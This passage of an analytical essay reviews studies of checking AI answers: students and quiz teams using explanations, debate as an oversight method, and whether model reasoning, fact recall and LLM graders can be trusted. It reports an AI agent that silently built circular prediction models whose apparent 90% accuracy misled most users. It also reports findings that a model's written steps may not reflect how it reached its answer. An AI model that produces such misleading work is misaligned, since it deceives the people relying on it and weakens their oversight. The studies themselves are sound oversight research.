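Checking an AI system's answer should be easier when everything the reader needs is on the page. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a task of this kind in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of 80 university students in science and engineering. Each student answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose six questions the model got right and four it got wrong. All four groups of students saw the model's answers, and three also saw additional material.

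| What students saw with the answer | Right when the answer is right | Right when the answer is wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students were more accurate on both kinds of question when they saw the model's explanation than when they saw only its answer. With explanations, they also scored well above the model's own 60%, which they could not have done by deferring to it at random. When the model was wrong, they had to find the right option among several, so general suspicion of the model would not have been enough. Unlike the tutors and the online panel, the students seem to have used the explanations partly as something to check.

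An LSAT question gives the whole argument, so the reader needs skill in logic but no outside knowledge of the subject. This fits the evidence from intelligence analysis, where people without special knowledge could benefit from instruction in how to combine facts they had been given. LSAT results don't show what an explanation would do for someone who lacks the facts a task requires.

No group worked without AI, so it isn't clear how many of the four misleading questions students would have got right alone. With only four such questions, one obviously bad explanation could account for much of the students' recovery from the model's wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues also report exactly the same test statistic for this recovery as for overall accuracy, which is probably a copying error. Even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the model's wrong answers uncorrected.

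The same team got a different result with visual puzzles, in which the solver works out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students solved each puzzle alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the answer and was 49% after the explanation, while their confidence barely changed after the answer and rose only after the explanation.

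In another experiment, with 100 students, those who read model-written explanations recovered from only 16% of wrong answers. This was the lowest rate for any format, though the differences between formats fell just short of significance. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers can easily compare a written explanation with a written argument, but with a puzzle they must first translate the words into shapes and positions. This is plausible, but the puzzle explanations also came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and may have been worse.

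### Skilled quiz players

Quiz players know a lot about the subjects on which they take advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked AI systems as teammates. For each part of a bonus question, the team agreed on its own answer, saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The questions were designed to be hard for both people and machines, but in different ways.

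The teams' own answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers were right 82% of the time. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59% of the time, and always knowing which AI system to believe would have raised that to only 78%. The teams were therefore combining their own knowledge with what the systems offered. When their own answer was right, they switched to a wrong AI answer less than 2% of the time.

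Recognition probably explains much of this success. A player who can't think of a composer's name may immediately recognize it as right when a teammate suggests it. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted why teams changed their answers. Teams relied on agreement between AI systems in 55% of these decisions, on their own knowledge in 35%, and on the explanations in only 4%.

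The players weren't especially good at judging the explanations. Coherent reasoning and a grasp of the question were among the best signs that an AI answer was right, but the players' choices depended more on whether an explanation quoted the question or shared its wording. A system can easily produce those features without understanding anything.

Teams that knew more were not better at using advice. Teams with mid-range knowledge struck the best balance between accepting and rejecting it, while one of the strongest teams rejected too much good advice and a weak one accepted too much bad advice. Nine teams are too few to establish a pattern. The evidence was clearer that an AI system could do harm by supporting a team's first impression. When one system repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other system's right answer in 64.5% of cases.

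### Experts who didn't look

Expertise doesn't help people who don't check the explanation an AI system gives them. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals at a technology company had half an hour to work with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, on a model to predict which employees would leave a firm. The data contained no record of who had left, and this was stated in the instructions.

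When left to itself, the agent tended to make up a proxy for leaving and then predict that proxy from the same data it had used to define it. For example, if it counted everyone who sends few emails as a leaver, it could predict these "leavers" almost perfectly from the number of emails they send. Such a model looks over 90% accurate, but that figure doesn't measure how well it predicts who will actually leave.

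The researchers classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on how participants rated their own data-science skills and experience. Afterwards they asked each participant what their model did and how it worked. Experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. No novice scored above 60%, but three experts scored zero. Ma and colleagues write that expertise "raised the ceiling on understanding, but not the floor". The experts with low scores had left nearly everything to the agent. One of them handed the work to three more agents, did not look at their reasoning, and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

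Of the 15 people who built a model, 11 built a circular one without noticing, including four experts. The only two participants who spotted or avoided the problem were data scientists who had guided the agent closely and questioned its output.

We would expect this if relevant knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for checking, though the evidence is thin. Only 18 people answered the questions, so the 29-point gap between experts and novices has a margin of error of more than 30 points, and Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses to test. People who stayed more involved understood more but finished less, so experts short of time may reasonably have settled for finishing work they didn't understand.

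Another exercise suggests that some failures to check have little to do with expertise. Participants reviewed a flawed analysis without AI. More than half of them caught most of the errors that were plain from the text alone. The text also explained what a negative correlation would mean, although the results showed practically no correlation (−0.005). Nobody noticed this mismatch, which required comparing a sentence with a number in the same document.

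### Two systems arguing before a judge

A reader who can't find the flaw in an explanation may still recognise it when someone points it out. AI safety researchers have drawn on this idea to propose debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than they have. Two systems argue for different answers and reply to each other's arguments, and then a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. The researchers hope that a false answer will be harder to defend, because it must depend on a false claim or an omission that the opponent can expose, and that the judge will then have to settle only the point in dispute.

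In a debate, a judge can't simply defer to the AI because the two systems argue for different answers. If she can't tell which argument is better, she will be right half the time. If she could instead defer to a single system that is right 80% of the time, the debate would help her only if she picked the right side in more than 80% of cases. Debate is most useful when nobody knows how far to trust a system. A fair test therefore compares it with a single adviser that argues for the right answer in half of the cases and for a wrong one in the rest, so that deferring to the adviser is also no better than guessing.

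Whether a debate can help also depends on whether the judge lacks information or expertise. A judge who lacks only information would see the answer once someone showed her the evidence, while one who lacks expertise can see all the evidence and still not know what it means. Researchers often test debate by hiding a story from the judge and letting the debaters quote from it. If the question is why a character left home, a quotation may give any reader the answer. Success in such an experiment shows that debate can pass on information.

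The student with the pravastatin patient already has the notes. Suppose one system argues for statin myopathy, the other replies that a statin doesn't explain the weight loss, and the first answers that people who take statins are often trying to lose weight. The debate has drawn his attention to a symptom that helps tell the diagnoses apart, which a blank form might not have done, and it has raised thyroid disease as an alternative. But he still has to decide how much the weight loss counts against the statin, and both replies sound reasonable to him. A doctor who knows thyroid disease could decide quickly. To find out whether debate can make up for missing expertise, researchers would need to show every judge the full evidence and measure beforehand what each one knows.

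In the quiz tournaments, teams often saw two AI systems give reasons for different answers, much as in a debate, but neither system could reply to the other. The share of these disagreements in which teams picked the right system rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. The teams may have become better at judging arguments, but they were also learning which systems to trust, since they knew each one by a nickname and could see how often it was right.

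In one match, the players initially agreed with a system that reported 95% confidence. They switched to the answer of a system that reported 80% because its explanation cited the actual wording of the question, and they turned out to be right. They could check that citation against the question. An opponent might likewise have warned the dermatologists that a passage CORA cited did not establish CORA's answer. Any careful reader can settle a dispute about what the passage says, but judging whether a certain kind of rash rules out a disease requires some knowledge of dermatology.

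## AI models that reason before they answer or grade

Researchers who test doctors rarely know which facts each doctor had in memory. They can check this in a language model by asking about the same fact many times, with and without written reasoning, because no attempt affects the next. Models therefore allow a closer test of the strong claim than any of the experiments on people. If the claim is true of models, written reasoning should raise accuracy only where the model already has the relevant facts.

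### Working out an answer and recalling one

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does roughly the same amount of computation for each. Writing a chain of thought gives it more computation before it answers, and it can use each step in the next. Developers now train many models to reason this way by default, and some let users choose how long the reasoning runs. Researchers call using more computation when a model answers, rather than during training, test-time scaling.

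The extra steps are obviously useful when the model must work something out. For example, to name the Pink Floyd album that came out in the year Picasso died, it must first identify the year (1973) and then the album from that year (*The Dark Side of the Moon*). Their use is less obvious when the model needs only one fact, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010.

Both questions come from tests used by Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They argue that no amount of reasoning can supply a missing fact. Let *A* be the right answer, *M* the trained model and *R* its final response. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the model can't consult anything else, then

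*I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*)

The response depends on the fact only through the model, so it can't contain more information about the fact than the model does. If there are *m* equally likely answers, accuracy is at most (*I*(*A*; *M*) + log 2)/log *m*. For a birthday about which the model has no information, the maximum is 12%. This bound is loose, since a blind guess would be right once in 365 times.

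This is a mathematical version of the premise that a process aid adds no facts. It limits *r*, what a model could get right by using everything it has stored, but does not determine *f*, the share it gets right at first. A model that has stored a fact but fails to recall it still has room to improve.

### Longer reasoning about obscure facts

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models without search tools on three sets of questions. SimpleQA covers single obscure facts, FACTS Parametric contains questions like those people type into search engines, and FRAMES questions often require combining several facts. For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its scores barely changed.

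Wrong answers often became more common when models reasoned for longer. GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300. Most of the models could also say that they didn't know, and much of the increase came from their doing so less often. When gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, reasoned for longer, 95% of its new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had previously declined, so few of them replaced right answers. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers with longer reasoning, mostly because it declined more questions.

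Zhao and colleagues also see signs of confirmation bias. In one example, gpt-oss-20b first gives the date of a researcher's honour as "maybe in 2005", then adds made-up supporting details and ends by expressing fair confidence in the date, which is wrong. They report that wrong answers first appeared 17% of the way through the reasoning at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort. But the high-effort reasoning was over eight times as long, so the wrong answers probably appeared later in absolute terms. They were also followed by more text, in which the model could add arguments for them.

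All these comparisons are between some reasoning and more reasoning. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues compare some reasoning with little or none, and the results look quite different.

| Model | SimpleQA, reasoning off | SimpleQA, reasoning on | FRAMES, reasoning off | FRAMES, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% | 41% | 15% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 22% | 17% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 26% | 50% | 53% |
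| Qwen3-14B | 4% | 3% | 9% | 18% |

GPT-5 doubled its score on single-fact questions when it reasoned first, so reasoning can help even when there is nothing to work out. Part of the gain came from declining fewer questions, but its attempts also became more accurate, with 45% right without reasoning and 74% with it. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is less clear because its higher score came mostly from attempting more questions. About 30% of its attempts were right without reasoning and 32% with it. It may have been able to answer some of the additional questions without reasoning.

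Reasoning didn't help Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, on single facts, but it doubled the model's score on questions that combine them. The strong claim predicts this for a model that lacks most of the obscure facts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may not have had enough information, but they infer this from reasoning's failure to help it on single facts. The same circular inference weakens many of the studies of students.

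### A medical model made to think again

In *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps AI models answer medical exam questions. They trained versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, on medical questions paired with a stronger model's reasoning. These versions became more accurate as they reasoned for longer, up to about 4,000 tokens, and then their accuracy levelled off.

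The researchers also made the model reason for longer by replacing its stop signal with the word "Wait" whenever it was about to finish. This method had helped in mathematics but did little here. One question was which artery stops a horseshoe kidney (two kidneys joined at the bottom) from rising to its normal position. The model correctly chose the inferior mesenteric artery, but when made to continue, it recalled false information and changed its answer.

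Huang and colleagues conclude that missing medical knowledge is the main obstacle. They describe a question that required knowing which larger artery supplies a small one in the skull. The version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), trained on 1,000 examples, got this fact wrong and answered the question incorrectly, despite reasoning the longest. A version trained on 23,000 examples and another with 32 billion parameters got the fact right and answered after much shorter reasoning. Across all the tests, the three versions averaged 58%, 60% and 68%.

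These cases are open to the same objection as the reviews of doctors' errors. A reader can see that the model wrote something false, but can't tell whether it had stored the right fact and failed to retrieve it. The version trained on more examples also had more practice at reasoning, so its higher score isn't purely due to knowing more.

Telling the untrained models to reason step by step raised the average score by 2.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.3 for the 32-billion model and 1.0 for the 72-billion model. If the weak claim is right and size is a fair proxy for knowledge, the larger models should have gained more. The differences are small, though, and larger models may already reason somewhat without being told to.

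### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

A direct test must separately measure what a model has stored and what it can answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* for 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One example is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers showed it the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the fact, stopping just before the answer. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact, without reasoning. They counted the fact as stored if most of eight attempts at either task were right. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction (for example, where did Oasis first play, and which band first played at the Boardwalk?). The model had to get all four right most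 of the time.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts a model had stored but not recalled, and only 5–20% of those it hadn't stored.

The experiments on doctors and students lacked this comparison, which strongly favours the weak claim and comes close to supporting the strong one. The gain on unstored facts was 5–20% rather than zero, but a model may sometimes infer a fact from others it has stored, and the storage test may have missed some facts. Neither possibility would count against a claim about relevant knowledge.

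The size of the contrast is less certain. The strongest models had failed to store only about 40 to 110 of the facts, so their lower figures are based on few cases. The passing mark may also exaggerate the difference. A model that already handles three of the four questions needs only a small improvement to pass, and such near-passes are probably more common for stored facts than for unstored ones.

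Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from rarely read Wikipedia pages with facts from popular ones. The first three rows of the table come from their figures for Gemini 3 Pro, and the last row follows from them.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled with reasoning, if stored | 83.4% | 95.9% |
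| Share of recall failures that reasoning removed | 55% | 73% |

Reasoning added 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that it helps most where recall is weakest. This is true in percentage points, which measure how many more questions the model gets right. But the model had more than twice as many failures to recover among the rare facts, and it recovered a smaller share of them, so reasoning worked better on a given failure when the fact was popular.

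### Facts in the text and facts from a search

A model can also reason about facts it has never stored if the question supplies them. *MemoReason* (2026) tested models on factual material and on fictitious counterparts that they could not have memorised. On questions that required arithmetic, ordering events in time or drawing inferences, the reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B scored 15.0 points higher than the ordinary version on factual material and 12.6 points higher on fictitious material. The reasoning version writes out its reasoning but was also trained differently, so the written steps may not account for the whole gain. Most of the gain didn't depend on remembering the subject, much as science students could use explanations of LSAT questions without special knowledge of the topics.

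If a model can search, longer reasoning gives it more chances to find information it lacks. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini questions that depend on obscure, interlinked documents. With a search tool, more computation raised its accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut its wrong answers from 17% to 8%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged, and wrong answers rose by over ten percentage points.

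The search results are a content aid, but the model has to decide what to look for and when to stop, so process and content work together here. The strong claim is therefore of little use for predicting which questions the model can answer, as it is for a student who can look things up on the ward.

### Corrections and backfires in models

By the gain formula, reconsidering its answers makes a model more accurate only if *c*/*b* is greater than the odds that its first answer was right. Here *c* is the chance that the model corrects a wrong answer, and *b* is the chance that it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

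Huang and colleagues give examples of both kinds of change but don't count them. By the formula, if a model's first answers are 60% right and forced rethinking leaves accuracy flat, the model must be about 1.5 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If its first answers are 68% right, the ratio is 2.1. The larger model may therefore have been better at revising its answers than the smaller ones, even though none of them gained much. Or all of them may have rarely changed their answers.

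The requirement is much harder to meet when a model is already accurate. In *MemoReason*, gpt-oss-20b got 90.8% of the factual questions right at low effort, 94.3% at medium and 92.7% at high. To improve on 94.3%, longer reasoning must be over 16 times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one. If it corrected nothing, spoiling just 1.7% of the right answers would account for the fall. A decline of this size therefore reflects how little was left to correct and doesn't show that the longer reasoning was bad. Accuracy on the fictitious questions fell by the same amount.

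Calderon and colleagues come closest to reporting *c* separately for facts a model has stored and facts it hasn't. Their recovery rates put it at 0.40–0.65 for stored facts and 0.05–0.20 for the rest. But we can't get *b* from their classification, because a fact that a model recalls without reasoning counts as recalled even if the model misses it after reasoning. We therefore know that storing a fact makes a correction much more likely, but not whether it also makes reasoning less likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one, as we would expect.

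### Grading with and without the right answer

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers, since human experts are slow and expensive. A grader that is given the correct answer needs little knowledge of the subject. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to grade answers from much stronger models, including GPT-5, and gave it the correct answer to every question. When they checked 300 of its grades against human judgement, they found two disagreements.

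*KCSAT-ML* (2026) reports a larger check, on mathematics questions with whole-number answers. GPT-5, again given the right answer, agreed with a simple matching rule on 99.3% of about 70,000 answers. It leaned towards leniency, accepting 351 of the 483 answers on which the two disagreed, although the paper concludes that it had no systematic tendency to accept or reject. This leniency has a tiny effect on scores, and a few awkwardly worded questions could explain it, because the same questions recur many times.

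AI models are much worse at grading answers to questions they can't answer themselves. *No Free Labels* (2025) found this by comparing model graders with human annotators on 1,200 answers. The paper recommends giving the grader a correct answer written by a person.

High average agreement can hide this problem. In an invented example, a grader agrees with experts 95% of the time on questions it can answer and 60% of the time on the rest. If it can answer 85% of the questions on an exam, its overall agreement is about 90%, which looks reliable. On a harder exam where it can answer only 30%, agreement falls to about 70%. Graders are therefore least reliable on the hardest questions, where developers most need to compare new models.

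Recognising an answer is easier than producing one, which could help graders do better than this. Calderon and colleagues found that most models had more trouble with questions that reversed the order in which Wikipedia gave a fact, but not when they could choose from four options. Grading is harder than choosing from options, because a grader usually sees a single answer, which may be wrong, and has no right one to compare it with.

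Statistical corrections can't do much to make up for a weak grader. Researchers sometimes have experts mark a small sample, then use those marks to correct for the grader's biases. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it is grading, no such method can reduce the number of expert marks needed by more than half. An evaluation that would otherwise need 1,000 expert marks would still need at least 500. This is a serious limit when testing a new model that may be better than every available grader.

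*No Free Labels* doesn't separate questions whose answers the grader hasn't stored from those whose answers it has stored but can't recall. If the results from Wikipedia carry over to grading, reasoning first should help when the grader has stored the answer but do little when it hasn't. Researchers could test this by sorting the questions with Calderon and colleagues' storage test, then comparing the grader's results with reasoning on and off.

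### Rubrics that experts write

Essays and legal opinions often have no single right answer, so experts write a rubric instead. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade written legal answers, a detailed, task-specific rubric does the most to align a model's grades with human ones. The review also notes that agreement is not enough under examination law, which requires a grade to apply a stated standard and come with a justification, even when a good answer differs from the sample solution.

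*BenGER* (2026) tested model graders on legal reasoning in German law. The grader's average mark differed from the human reviewers' average by only 0.01 points. Because large errors in both directions can cancel out in an average, the researchers also tested whether the grader could stand in for a human expert. GPT-5.4-mini passed this test on answers written by people but failed on answers written by AI systems.

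The grader agreed with people most closely where the rubric gave structured criteria and least on presentation and form. Its marks for whether the legal result was correct had a correlation with human marks of 0.76 for human answers and 0.62 for AI answers. One explanation is that people who don't know the law tend to write less like lawyers, while an AI system can write a fluent opinion that reaches the wrong result. A grader would then need legal knowledge to tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones. AI answers might also differ less in quality, which lowers a correlation even if the grader is equally good.

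An earlier experiment, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), used the exam for members of Poland's appeal chamber for public procurement. Three models scored 70 to 74 points on the knowledge test, where the examining committee expected over 90%, and one model's grades for written work differed substantially from the committee's. Weak knowledge and unreliable grading appeared together, but the study can't show that one caused the other without comparing them question by question. The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones.

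In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) compared expert standards with AI-written rubrics for judging the sources that AI systems cite in answers about the news. One grader used standards drawn from interviews with experts. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, wrote their own rubrics from a short description of the task and some examples. The researchers work with Forum AI, which builds automated graders.

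| Agreement with experts | Expert standards | Claude Code's own rubric | Codex's own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Detecting bad sources (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking of whole answers (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in score, out of 100 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The grader with expert standards also ran on Claude Code, so a more capable model can't explain its advantage over Claude Code's own rubric. But the comparison favoured the expert grader in other ways. The company had tuned it on sources that experts had already labelled, while the agents saw no labels and could revise their work only once. The experts' categories also determined what counted as a bad source, so an agent that was more tolerant of company websites would lose marks for a reasonable difference of opinion.

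The agents probably had enough information about the sources but lacked the panel's standard for judging them. A current model can usually identify RT as a Russian state broadcaster, but it can't work out by reasoning which kinds of source a particular panel has decided to count against an answer. The knowledge a grader needs therefore includes the standard it is supposed to apply, which someone has to write down however much knowledge of the subject the model has.

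### Newer models and the findings of 2025

Models also differ from people in how quickly their knowledge can change. Calderon and colleagues found that the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the largest. The share that a model had stored but couldn't recall did not shrink in the same way. So, at least for a while, the share of errors that reasoning can correct rises as models grow.

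Huang and colleagues concluded that missing knowledge is the main obstacle, which may well have been right for a model with 7 billion parameters in early 2025. That no longer holds for the strongest models a year later on facts like those in Wikipedia, where over 70% of GPT-5.2's errors were failures to recall something it had stored. Medicine could be different, because much of what a specialist knows appears in few documents, and Calderon and colleagues did not test medical knowledge.

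The broad claim in Zhao and colleagues' title has also held up poorly, since moderate reasoning clearly helps strong models recall facts. Their narrower finding, that going from moderate to long reasoning adds little, has held up better. The results for gpt-oss-20b in *MemoReason* agree with it, though that model is also from 2025. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, the newest models that Calderon and colleagues tested, already have successors, which could gain less from reasoning if they recall more facts without it.

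### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A model's written reasoning may not change its answer in the way we assume a reflection table changes a doctor's mind, which is by making her compare the findings. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examines why reasoning helps models answer questions that need only one fact, and identifies two mechanisms. First, writing related facts can help the model recall the right one, much as thinking of a colleague's office may bring back her name. Second, the extra tokens act as a "computational buffer", giving the model more computation regardless of their content.

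To the extent that the second mechanism is at work, a model can write a sensible argument and reach the right answer without the argument having led to it. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point: the reasoning that best helps a model recall a fact need not be logical or make sense to a reader. The paper also shows that models don't recall facts as well as they could by default, and that training can improve their recall. Such training rewards right answers, so it doesn't particularly encourage steps that explain them.

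People's written reasoning can also be misleading, as it was for the analysts whose conclusions did not match their own ACH matrices. Others could find that mismatch by comparing the matrix with the conclusion. The same check may not work for a model, because its written steps can agree with its answer even when the answer came from computation that the steps don't show.

The written steps still contain some evidence about whether the answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model's final answer is more likely to be wrong when its reasoning contains an invented fact, and that choosing chains of thought without invented facts makes answers more accurate. A doctor or examiner could also check each fact in a model's reasoning, but they would have to know those facts or look them up.
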